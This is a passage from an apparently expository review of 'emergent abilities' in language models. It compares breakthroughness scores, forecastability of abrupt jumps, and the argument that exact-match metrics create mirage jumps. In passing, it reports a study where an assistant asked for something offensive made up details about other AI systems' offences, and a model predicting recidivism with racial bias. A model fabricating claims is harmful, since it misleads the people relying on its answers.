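Even with the checking by hand, the resulting lists only partly match the labels that Wei and colleagues gave the same tasks:

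| Label from Wei and colleagues | Of Xia and colleagues' 12 linearity tasks | Of their 6 breakthroughness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 7 | 2 |
| Emergent | 3 | 3 |
| Flat | 1 | 0 |
| Above chance but unrelated to scale | 1 | 0 |
| Too few examples | 0 | 1 |

The two lists agree on 10 of the 18 tasks, if "smoothly increasing" counts as matching linearity and "emergent" as matching breakthroughness. Some of the disagreement may be real, because Wei and colleagues looked at GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM instead of OPT, and a task can have different curves in different model families. But Wei and colleagues declined to classify one of the six breakthroughness tasks, a set of questions about the Tao, because it had too few examples, so its place on the breakthroughness list may well be noise.

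Berti and colleagues list figure-of-speech detection among the tasks with high breakthroughness in BIG-bench, and Wei and colleagues label it emergent, but it is on the linearity list for OPT. Berti and colleagues also list a periodic table task as having high breakthroughness, while Wei and colleagues label it smoothly increasing. Readers who see a task described as having "high breakthroughness" therefore need to know which model family produced the curve.

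Xia and colleagues then filled in the gaps between the final models with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. They plotted accuracy against validation perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token on text held out from training. Average accuracy on the six breakthroughness tasks rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.1. Around the same point, the perplexities of correct and incorrect answers began to diverge in the two largest models. On the linearity tasks, accuracy rose gradually.

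For the individual breakthroughness tasks, however, Xia and colleagues describe the growth during training as smooth and continuous, despite the sudden improvements between final models. Similarly, in the table above, a jump between two models became a climb once models in between were added. The training curves are weaker evidence than extra model sizes would be, because a half-trained large model is not the same as a fully trained medium-sized one. Xia and colleagues also report substantial fluctuations in the curves, so calling them smooth required some judgement.

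Schaeffer and colleagues used the breakthroughness formula under another name, the "emergence score", to find out which BIG-bench metrics produce apparent emergence. They write that a high score "only suggests emergence", and for this reason they repeated the analysis with Wei's hand-labelled list. That caution seems right. They also warn about multiple comparisons. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, a few combinations could look emergent by luck. (They put the total at around a million. The product of their own numbers is 88,000, which is still plenty.)

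Searching for high scores among training runs carries the same risk. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose the seeds with the most extreme scores to show that the same training setup can produce both kinds of curve.

There is no agreed cutoff for a breakthrough. Berti and colleagues attribute a cutoff of 100 to Schaeffer and colleagues. They argue that it is too strict and that scores between 20 and 100 might also reasonably count. Their example is four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so breakthroughness is 85 / 10 = 8.5. They're right that this looks like a jump, but 8.5 is also below the cutoff of 20 they propose.

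Lowering the cutoff to 8 would include their example, but also curves with no jump. Thirteen LaMDA models whose scores rose in equal steps would get a breakthroughness of 12. Even a cutoff of 100 does not guarantee a departure from steady growth per parameter, since the straight line at GPT-3's sizes gets 125. Any cutoff would have to depend at least on the number of models, their spacing and the number of questions, so it would be simpler to look at the curve.

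### Which of the four claims they test

The four invented curves from the start of the discussion can show what affects the scores. Each curve covers six models, so a perfectly even rise gets 5 on both scores.

| Claim that holds | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Sharpness | 2.9 | 21 |
| Discontinuity | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Unpredictability | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Breakthroughness is much higher for the sharpness curve than for the other three. The curve with a real discontinuity scores 6.5, while the smooth one scores 21. A formula based only on a handful of scores could not do much better here, because it has no information about what happens between the models.

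Low linearity is harder to interpret because it shows that the steps were uneven or changed direction, but not which. The sharpness and unpredictability curves have almost the same linearity, although the first makes most of its rise in a single step and the second rises and then falls. Breakthroughness distinguishes the two curves.

A high breakthroughness score also doesn't show that performance was unpredictable, although Berti and colleagues describe it as performance that "jumped unpredictably". The sharpness curve has the highest breakthroughness of the four, but precise scores for its smaller models would have been enough to forecast the rest of the curve. Breakthroughness doesn't detect presence either, since the presence curve gets the same value as any other even rise.

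Breakthroughness therefore measures sharpness only relative to the model sizes that someone chose to train and test. Adding a model to the sharpness curve midway between each neighbouring pair on a logarithmic axis would give eleven models on the same curve, but raise breakthroughness from 21 to 40. The score would rise because the median step would shrink by more than the largest one. In the earlier example, extra models inside the gap cut the score from 80 to 4.3. Adding models can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on their sizes, so a breakthroughness score means little without the list of model sizes used.

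## Emergent as a surprise alongside predictable loss

A breakthroughness score describes a performance curve that has already been measured, while Ganguli and colleagues focus on what developers can know before they train the next model. They argue that developers can forecast its general performance, but that its performance on a specific task can rise abruptly and without warning. Other researchers often use this as a definition of emergence, though Ganguli and colleagues don't offer it as one. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if it surprises people who could predict the loss.

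Ganguli and colleagues use "general performance" to refer to both loss on a broad range of text, which falls predictably with scale, and scores on many tasks, which on average improve as loss falls. They describe this correlation as loose. They worry that, because predictable loss makes larger models a fairly safe investment, companies will keep building them without knowing which abilities, including harmful ones, the models will have.

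### How one task can jump while average loss stays smooth

Their explanation is that any one task is a "tiny slice" of everything a model might output. Suppose a task supplies one token in every 100,000 of the text used to measure loss. If the loss on that token falls from 5 to 0.1 between one model and the next, the probability of the correct token rises from 0.7% to 90%, but average loss falls by only 4.9 / 100,000, or about 0.00005. In the earlier scaling-law example, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss from 3.0 to 2.5, a drop 10,000 times as large, so nobody could tell from the loss curve whether the model had learned the task.

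The same calculation limits how many jumps can occur while the loss curve stays smooth. If 10,000 tasks of this size all jumped between the same two models, average loss would fall by an extra 0.49, which would be easy to see. Jumps that coincide with smooth loss must therefore be few, small, or spread over different scales.

Some evidence suggests that this spreading also occurs within single training runs. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that a model improves abruptly many times, but that averaging the loss hides these improvements because they happen at different times. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by how their losses changed during training, which separated the digit positions. When they also split each loss change by the direction of parameter movement, they could identify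 the skill of carrying a digit, which the ordinary loss curves had not revealed.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) compares two training runs of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. In one run, the model improved at using every length of context at about the same time. In the other, it improved at one length after another, and the overall loss fell much more gradually. The first run had fewer saved checkpoints around that point, so its improvements may only look simultaneous. Both papers study changes during a training run, whereas Ganguli and colleagues mostly compare models of different sizes, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same in both cases.

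Ganguli and colleagues also compare tasks to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. If each day's temperature differed from the norm by about 4 degrees, independently of the other days, the average over 90 days would differ by only about 0.4 degrees. This explains why one task might be harder to forecast than an average of many, but not why a score would stay near zero for several model sizes, then rise steeply and remain high, since a warm day is often followed by a cold one.

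Both arguments show only that abilities could appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly. As evidence that some do, Ganguli and colleagues rely on three examples: GPT-3's three-digit addition, MMLU and writing short programs.

### Gopher on MMLU

Every Gopher model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, and the one with 280 billion scored 60%. But MMLU is an odd example of a specific capability, because it's an average over 57 subjects. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) takes much the same position as Ganguli and colleagues, that overall improvement is predictable and specific capabilities have been hard to predict. But it cites MMLU as a broad benchmark on which performance improves consistently with scale. MMLU can't be good evidence for both claims unless someone defines which capabilities count as general and which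 as specific.

The subjects did not improve equally. Between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, the Gopher models' score on high school psychology rose from 31.4% to 81.8%, while high school mathematics went from 23.0% to 23.7%. The Gopher family has no models between these two sizes, but if the subjects that improved did so at different sizes, such models would probably show a fairly smooth rise in the average score.

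When two models differ 40-fold in size, almost any improvement between them looks like a jump. *Scaling Language Models* reports a "step change" between two such models in 41 of 51 categories of BIG-bench task. Ganguli and colleagues have the impression that abrupt jumps happen in only a minority of tasks, though not rarely. Both statements can be true, because many of the 41 step changes may be gradual improvement over that increase in size.

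### Writing short programs

The third example comes from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). They collected 974 simple programming problems, each with a description and three tests, and had Google models from 244 million to 137 billion parameters write 80 Python programs for each problem they were tested on. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests. Ganguli and colleagues, who give the largest model's size as 138 billion parameters, report that the share of correct programs rose from 6% to 13% between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters, after very small increases over the previous hundredfold growth in model size.

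It is hard to call this a jump by the other criteria. The ability was not absent in smaller models, as a comparison on 100 of the problems shows:

| Parameters | Problems solved by at least one of 80 programs | Share of programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 35% | 4.5% |
| 68 billion | 48% | 8.0% |
| 137 billion | 63% | 20.8% |

The claim that the rise was sharp is better supported, but it depends on whether model size is plotted on a logarithmic or a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, a rise from 6% to 13% in one doubling is steep, since all the earlier doublings together had added at most 6 points. On a linear axis, the rise is close to steady growth, since a straight line from zero through the 68-billion-parameter result predicts 12% for the largest model. In the 100-problem comparison, the rise gets steeper even on a linear axis, because the first 60 billion extra parameters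 added 3.6 points and the next 69 billion added 12.8. There was no model between the two largest to test for a discontinuity.

Austin and colleagues themselves describe performance as growing roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. They mean the share of problems that at least one program solved, which they call quite predictable. They found the share of correct programs less predictable, and that is the measure Ganguli and colleagues chose. (The first measure isn't perfectly tidy either. In the table it gains 13 points over three doublings and then 15 over one.)

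The prompt mattered nearly as much as the extra parameters. The largest model wrote correct programs 10.2% of the time when the prompt gave only the name of the function to write and none of the problem's three tests, and 16.8% of the time when it showed all three tests. A forecaster who had the right curve but expected a different prompt could have been wrong by almost as much as the reported jump.

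### Three kinds of surprise

Ganguli and colleagues group these results with two other kinds of surprise, which need different evidence.

The examples so far are all abrupt rises on a known task, where a larger model did much better than expected from smaller models' scores on the same test. Only a scaling curve can support the claim that a rise was abrupt.

Another kind of surprise is an ability that nobody had thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models descriptions of people arrested in a Florida county and asked whether each would reoffend. They chose the task because they think language models should never do it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm whose racial bias journalists had documented. When the prompt mentioned race, the rate at which the model wrongly predicted reoffending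 was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

Ganguli and colleagues introduce this as a case of "abrupt emergence", but accuracy rose gradually with model size. The surprise was that a general text model could do the task at all, and that it did so with this bias. Asking one model the new question would have been enough to discover this, and testing more model sizes would not have helped without that question. The natural remedy is therefore red teaming, which they recommend elsewhere in the paper and in which people deliberately search for harmful behaviour before release.

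Finally, a single output can be unexpected even when the model, task and prompt are all familiar. This kind of surprise doesn't require a second model either. Ganguli and colleagues asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive, and it listed offences by other AI systems, making up some of the details. They also found that the average toxicity of the models' text rose smoothly with model size. The weather comparison fits this case best, because the average follows a trend but the individual reply is hard to guess.

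*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) draws a related distinction between predicting which abilities a model of a given size will develop from a given amount of text and predicting every ability that language models could ever develop, a list that may have no end. Scaling curves can help with the first problem, at least for abilities that someone has a test for, but not with the second, because nobody can plot scores on a task that nobody has thought of.

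### What the criterion leaves out

In a policy memo from September 2022, Ganguli and colleagues write that individual capabilities "can't be predicted ahead of time". They don't name anyone who tried and failed to predict one, or say how far off a prediction would have to be to count as a failure. They also call for research into leading indicators of abrupt jumps, so their claim is best read as applying to the methods of 2022.

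An older test from the study of artificial life (computer simulations of lifelike systems) is more explicit about who is surprised. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed it in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* as a kind of certification mark, because the field had no formal definition of emergence. Its three conditions are design, observation and surprise. *Emergent engineering* explains that the observer must be fully aware of how the designer built the system, so surprise that comes from not knowing the design doesn't count. Krakauer and colleagues suggest a similar baseline for language models when they write that claims of emergence assume a capability is unexpected given the training data and the model's size.

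Whether an ability counts as a surprise depends on the forecasting rule, even when the observer's knowledge is fixed. Suppose a forecaster has only the scores of the two next-largest models and draws a straight line through them. These are the Gopher models with 1.4 and 7.1 billion parameters for MMLU, and the models with 8 and 68 billion parameters in the 100-problem comparison for programs.

| Forecasting rule | Gopher on MMLU, 280 billion | Correct programs, 137 billion |
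|---|---|---|
| Straight line on a logarithmic axis | 34.5% | 9.2% |
| Straight line on a linear axis | over 100% | 12.1% |
| Actual score | 60.0% | 20.8% |

With an error tolerance of 10 points, the MMLU score is a surprise under both rules, but one forecast is too high and the other too low. The programming score is a surprise only on the logarithmic axis, where the forecast is 11.6 points too low, compared with 8.7 points too low on the linear axis. With a tolerance of 5 points, the programming score would be a surprise under both rules, and with a tolerance of 15 points, under neither.

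Whether a benchmark result is surprising also depends on whose forecast it is compared with, and when. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported in March 2022 that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, already above the 63.4% that competitive forecasters had predicted for June 2023. Steinhardt, whose group ran the forecasting contest, found in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the best result by June 2022 was in the far tail of the forecasters' probability distribution. This is a proper surprise because the forecasters, date and odds are all identified. However, the contest website limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated about a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside Lifland's own 90% interval without this limit. The next year's best score, 86.4%, was unsurprising relative to a forecast that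 Steinhardt had registered in advance, falling at its 66th percentile according to *AI forecasting two years in*.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects to definitions of this kind because they give the false impression that only unpredictable abilities are emergent. Its example is researchers who only ever used models large enough to have all the abilities in question. They would have no failed extrapolation because they had no small models to extrapolate from, but their models could do the same things. This is a good objection if "emergent" is supposed to describe the model. It matters less to a developer deciding whether to train a larger model, who needs to know whether the available forecasts can be trusted.

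To turn surprise into a test, someone has to write down the following before seeing the larger model's score:

- who or what makes the forecast, and which results and facts about training it may use
- the rule that turns this information into a predicted score, or a probability distribution over scores
- the task, prompt and metric, and the size and training data of the model
- the error that would count as a surprise
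- a forecast of the same model's loss, with its own tolerance.

The loss forecast is needed because the claim is partly that loss is predictable. It needs a tolerance because even a good forecast is far too coarse to detect a change on a single task. An error of 0.05 would be small for most purposes, but it is a thousand times the change in average loss from the one-in-100,000 task.

The list of tasks also has to be fixed in advance. The Gopher models were tested on 152 tasks. If someone had made a perfectly calibrated 95% prediction interval for each task, about 8 results would still have fallen outside their intervals. Picking out those 8 afterwards would produce a convincing set of surprises even though the forecasting method had worked correctly.

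Later studies have come closer to this standard. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) often forecast from weak models alone where performance on tasks labelled emergent would rise sharply, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested forecasts with preset rules and a cap on false alarms. Gopher's MMLU scores support, at most, a narrower claim made in hindsight, that the largest model scored 25.5 points above a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

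## The objection that the choice of metric creates the jump

Exact-match scores can jump unexpectedly even when the underlying probabilities change gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this explains many reports of emergence. They say the error rate per token falls smoothly as models grow, and the jump appears because the researcher chose a metric that distorts it. As a secondary cause, they say many tests have too few questions to show that small models sometimes succeed.

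Wei and colleagues warned that scoring long answers by exact match might make "compounding incremental improvements" look like emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues later expressed this idea as a formula and tested it.

### From smooth loss to a steep score

The derivation starts from the power law L(N) = (N/c)^α, with a negative α, and applies it to the tokens of the correct answer. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right token, so p = exp(−L(N)). This rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. If an answer has k tokens, and the model gets each one right or wrong independently of the others, the probability of an exact match is

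p^k = exp(−k × L(N))

Token edit distance gives partial credit instead. It counts the tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. Leaving aside insertions and deletions, its expected value is k(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of five tokens:

| Probability of each correct token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
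|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Each step removes half an error, but the gains in exact match grow from 5 points to 26. Neither column has a true jump, because p⁵ is a smooth function of p. The argument about exact match is therefore about how steeply the score rises.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that token errors are independent. Suppose p averages 0.5 because the model gets every token right on half of the questions and every token wrong on the other half. Exact match is then 50% instead of 3%, and it rises in step with per-token accuracy, so the metric can't create a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false and use it as an approximation.

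Under this formula, a longer answer delays the rise in exact match but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis, because multiplying the loss by k has the same effect as shrinking every model by a fixed factor. With an α of −0.5, a model needs 16 times as many parameters to get four-token answers right half the time as it needs for one-token answers, but the two curves have the same shape. Tasks with long answers look more emergent because the smaller models in the test fall on the flat part of the curve.

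A power law has to be steep to produce the published jumps, and GPT-3's results on three-digit addition suggest that a single power law can't explain the jump on that task. Under the formula, −ln(score) equals k times the loss, so the exponent can be calculated from the scores without knowing k. From 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, it is about −0.08. Continuing that trend gives a score of 2.7% at 175 billion parameters, but the model scored 80.4%. Between 6.7 and 175 billion, the exponent is about −0.94. The calculation is rough because it treats all sums as equally hard and the smallest models scored barely above guessing. But it suggests that exact-match scoring doesn't fully explain the jump, and that the underlying improvement also sped up.

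Schaeffer and colleagues write that they use the power law only for illustration and don't need this exact form. If the power law is wrong, their claim of smoothness is weakened less than their claim of predictability, because a forecaster needs some form to extrapolate. They also discuss a rival explanation, that the power law itself has a break, and accept that both explanations could be true.

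### GPT-3's arithmetic, rescored and retested

In their first experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered through its public interface, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose steeply. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, they found gradual improvement.

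Exact match fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. Both results match the formulas, which suggests that the independence approximation is reasonable for these tasks.

They then generated more test questions, which might matter because a small test can miss rare successes. By the formula, if p is 0.2, a model gets a five-token answer right 0.03% of the time, so a test of 1,000 questions has about a 73% chance of recording no successes. The same test contains 5,000 answer tokens, enough to measure p to within about one percentage point. With the extra questions, every model scored above chance on both tasks, so even the small models had some of the ability.

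Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and an output of 2,724 differs by one digit but is wrong by 7,000. They also object that the plots with extra test data have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest.

The second objection is stronger. Testing on more questions can show that a small model scores 0.1% instead of zero, but the rise to nearly 100% is still steep on a linear axis. The extra data are evidence that small models don't completely lack the ability, but not that the rise is gradual. The four models tested, the largest of which is 26 times the size of the next largest, are also too few to establish that even the edit-distance curve is smooth.

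### When only an exact answer is useful

For some tasks, partial credit makes little sense. Wei and colleagues say that exact match is the only sensible metric for unscrambling words, because the task tests whether a model can manipulate the letters it was given. Likewise, a phone number with one wrong digit is useless.

Small gains per token can matter a great deal to someone who needs a long answer to be entirely right. If per-token accuracy p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point, the expected number of errors in a 200-token program falls from 2 to 0.2, and the chance of a program with no errors rises from 13% to 82%.

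Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, extend the derivation to training compute and find that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Once errors are rare, the error rate on a whole answer is about k times the loss, so halving the error rate requires halving the loss, which they estimate takes about 90 times as much compute.

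Some researchers argue that the right metric depends on what people value. In one of their examples, a software engineer checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants a higher success rate within that interval. This rate can't exceed 100%, so larger models eventually improve it very little. Another engineer wants to delegate the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate, and that length has no upper limit. The second engineer could therefore see growing differences between models that look nearly equal to the first.

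This reply makes "mirage" a misleading word for some of the cases, though it doesn't refute the derivation. A sharp rise in exact success can change what people can use the model for, even if gradual improvements in p explain the rise. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and say they know of no study of whether human judgement has such thresholds.

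### What the 92% refers to

Outside researchers did not have access to most of the other model families with reported emergent abilities, so Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if an ability really emerged in a model family, it should appear under every reasonable metric. Using the breakthroughness formula, they found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. The cases in Wei's hand-labelled list fell under only 4 metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

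The 92% figure describes only the metrics under which the cases were reported. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rescore all of those cases, so it is not known whether they would all vanish under a better metric. The other 8% were reported under different metrics, and nobody had shown that they survive a change of metric.

The 92% should also be compared with a base rate. If 90% of all BIG-bench curves used exact match or multiple-choice grading, it would be unsurprising that 92% of the emergent ones did. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-bench often scores one task under several metrics, so the absence of jumps under the other metrics is informative.

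A more direct test is to rescore the same outputs, which they could do for LaMDA because BIG-bench had published them. When they replaced multiple-choice grading with the Brier score on tasks where LaMDA's performance had jumped, the jumps disappeared. This is good evidence for those tasks, but Berti and colleagues count only three of them and note that performance on a task about Swahili proverbs didn't look emergent even under the original metric.

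Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps deliberately in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt abilities:

- They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly with network size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.
- They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single images rose gradually, but there was an apparent jump when a model got credit only for classifying every image in a sequence correctly.
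- They did the same with an older type of image network and handwritten digits, giving credit only if it classified a whole set correctly.

The arithmetic is the same as for tokens. If accuracy on one image rises from 80% to 99%, the chance of getting ten out of ten right rises from 11% to 90%. These experiments prove that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but they can't show how often this happened in the published results on language models.

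### Why classification tasks also jump

Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because they also occur on classification tasks such as MMLU and Word in Context. These tasks have no long answer in which small errors could compound.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading is itself discontinuous. This is true for a single question, but a benchmark score is an average over many. If the correct option becomes more probable than the wrong ones at different model sizes for different questions, the average rises gradually. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and each tenfold increase in parameters lets the model answer another 250 correctly. The score then rises by a steady 25 percentage points, even though the score on each question jumps. For the average to jump, many questions have to change at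 about the same model size, and the metric alone doesn't explain why they would.

Wei and colleagues also tested three tasks on which models write their answers, using every metric that BIG-bench provided. Some of these, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, give partial credit for text that resembles the reference answer. The jumps appeared under all of them.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a metric can give partial credit and still change abruptly. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a small increase in errors per token caused a steep fall in BLEU and a version of ROUGE. BLEU can give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because the score depends on matching four-word sequences and a three-word answer contains none. The simulations did not cover BLEURT, so they don't explain the jumps under that metric.

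A better test is the loss on the correct answers. On Wei and colleagues' six tasks, it improved early, which supports the idea that the scores hid progress. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also had an "elbow" where the score began to rise, so improvement on those tasks was not steady even under a continuous metric.

Wei and colleagues also argue that, in problems requiring several steps of reasoning, scoring only the final answer could explain why final answers improve late, but not why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above random. The formula might apply to the steps too, since each consists of several tokens that have to be right, but the experiments in the 2023 paper did not test this.

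### Tasks that need a minimum number of layers

Another reply is that some tasks are impossible for models below a certain size, whatever the metric. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Wei and colleagues suggest that the number of layers a task requires might grow at least in proportion to its number of sequential steps.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) proves a lower limit on the number of layers a model needs for one task of this kind. The model reads a chain of facts, such as "Alice lives in Switzerland. Bob lives with Alice. Charlie lives with Bob", and must output directly where Charlie lives. With D facts in the chain, it needs at least log₃(2D) layers, because it has to collect all the intermediate facts and each layer can at most triple the number collected.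 A chain of 5 facts needs at least 3 layers, and a chain of 14 at least 4.

The proof assumes that one position in the text can draw on another only if the two already share some information, and that the first then receives everything stored at the second. Muşat calls the result a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. This is right in principle, because a model that can't connect Charlie to Switzerland can only guess among the possible answers, and scoring it with a continuous metric would not change that.

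But the limit is much too low to explain the reported jumps. It would rule out a 12-layer model only for chains of about 266,000 facts or more. Real models probably need more layers than the minimum, as Muşat says, and in Muşat's experiments with small transformers, later facts in a chain required more layers. But depth alone was not sufficient, because models trained only on the final answer failed on chains of three facts at every depth from one to eight layers.

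A minimum depth doesn't guarantee a sharp benchmark curve either. If the test contains chains of many lengths, the average score can rise gradually, because each extra layer makes somewhat longer chains possible.

### Why a continuous metric may still be unpredictable

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) qualified the 2023 paper's claim that continuous metrics make performance predictable. All three of the 2023 authors worked on the later study with several others. They measured how closely the score on each individual question followed training compute, across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

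On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that those of the listed options added up to 1 reduced that share to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy weakened the relationship further.

Accuracy and the Brier score both depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong options get 0.2 each, it answers correctly, but if one of them gets 0.6, it answers wrongly. The full Brier score, which adds up the squared errors on all the options, is 0.48 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. Forecasting either metric therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf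 and colleagues argue that the effects of these differences do not cancel out when the scores are averaged over many questions.

The log-likelihood of the correct answer is easier to predict, but it may not measure the ability in question. If the probability of every option on a four-option question rises from 0.01 to 0.2, the log-likelihood of the correct one improves from −4.6 to −1.6. The model has become more likely to answer with one of the listed options, but it still doesn't favor the correct one. The study found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options did typically rise together as compute increased.

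Wei and colleagues found a related pattern on three classification tasks. The average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers moved together up to a certain model size and then separated, and accuracy rose substantially around that size. Some of the smooth progress before that point may therefore have had little to do with choosing the right answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues more generally that the dispute depends on what a metric shows about mastery of the task as well as on the metric's mathematical form.

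### The dispute in 2026 and the criterion it leaves

Authors still disagree about how much of the jump the metric explains. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* accepts that nonlinear metrics are largely responsible for the apparent sharpness, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. They consider it an open question which jumps reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

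The view of Barez and colleagues fits the evidence best, because several groups have found abrupt changes under continuous metrics. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, during training and across model sizes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that jumps at a threshold of pretraining loss remain under the Brier score. Zhao and colleagues find that repeated training runs still form separate clusters under a continuous metric.

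None of this contradicts the 2023 paper. It explicitly leaves open whether language models can have emergent abilities, and claims only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

Their position implies a stricter criterion for emergence, under which a jump counts only if it still appears with a continuous metric and on a test large enough to measure the small models' success rates. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is about 3 divided by the success rate. In the earlier example with five tokens and a p of 0.2, that is about 9,400 questions, and measuring the rate accurately would take many more.

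The researcher also has to choose the continuous metric before seeing the curve. A smooth transformation can make all the steps equal in any series of rising scores, so the metric has to measure the ability as well as remove the jump. On a multiple-choice test, the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct option and the strongest wrong one would be better than the log-likelihood of the correct option alone, because it doesn't improve when a model merely learns to favour the listed options.

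In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) recommends further checks, including trying different prompts, reporting results separately for easy and hard questions, and looking for an internal mechanism that explains the change. These checks would make a claim of emergence more convincing, but they go beyond the objection about metrics.

An ability that fails the stricter criterion can still be emergent in Wei and colleagues' original sense. In the table of five-token answers, exact match rises from 3% to 59%, a large practical difference even though the number of errors falls in a straight line. Passing the criterion doesn't establish a discontinuity, since testing models of intermediate size might still show a smooth curve.

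## Definitions based on training loss and on departure from a scaling law

The 2022 definition compares models by size, and readers must judge for themselves how far above random guessing a score has to be. Two later proposals each address one of these weaknesses. One compares models by pretraining loss instead, so a small, thoroughly trained model can rank ahead of a large undertrained one. The other replaces the reader's judgement with a mathematical test of the shape of the performance curve.

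### Lower loss instead of larger size

Du, Zeng and colleagues made the first proposal in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Model size was already a poor guide to ability by then. LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, because it had more and better-filtered text. Under their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. They also give a formula, in which a score of 0 means guessing:

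score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and f is a function that rises as the loss falls.

The formula also implies a minimum model size. For a fixed amount of training text, they take the loss to be L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model was, and N₀ and α are positive constants. The ability appears once L(N) is below η. Solving for N gives

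N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose N₀ is 100 million, α is 0.3, L∞ is 1.7 and η is 2.2. The smallest model with the ability then has about 1 billion parameters. If more training text lowered the whole loss curve by 0.1, about 550 million parameters would be enough. If η were below L∞, no model trained on that amount of text would have the ability, whatever its size. One loss threshold can therefore correspond to many size thresholds, which fits Wei and colleagues' remark that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed.

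To test this, Du and colleagues trained 31 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. These benchmarks tested general knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the GSM8K school maths problems, and a Chinese translation of those problems. On these, models of every size scored at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise.

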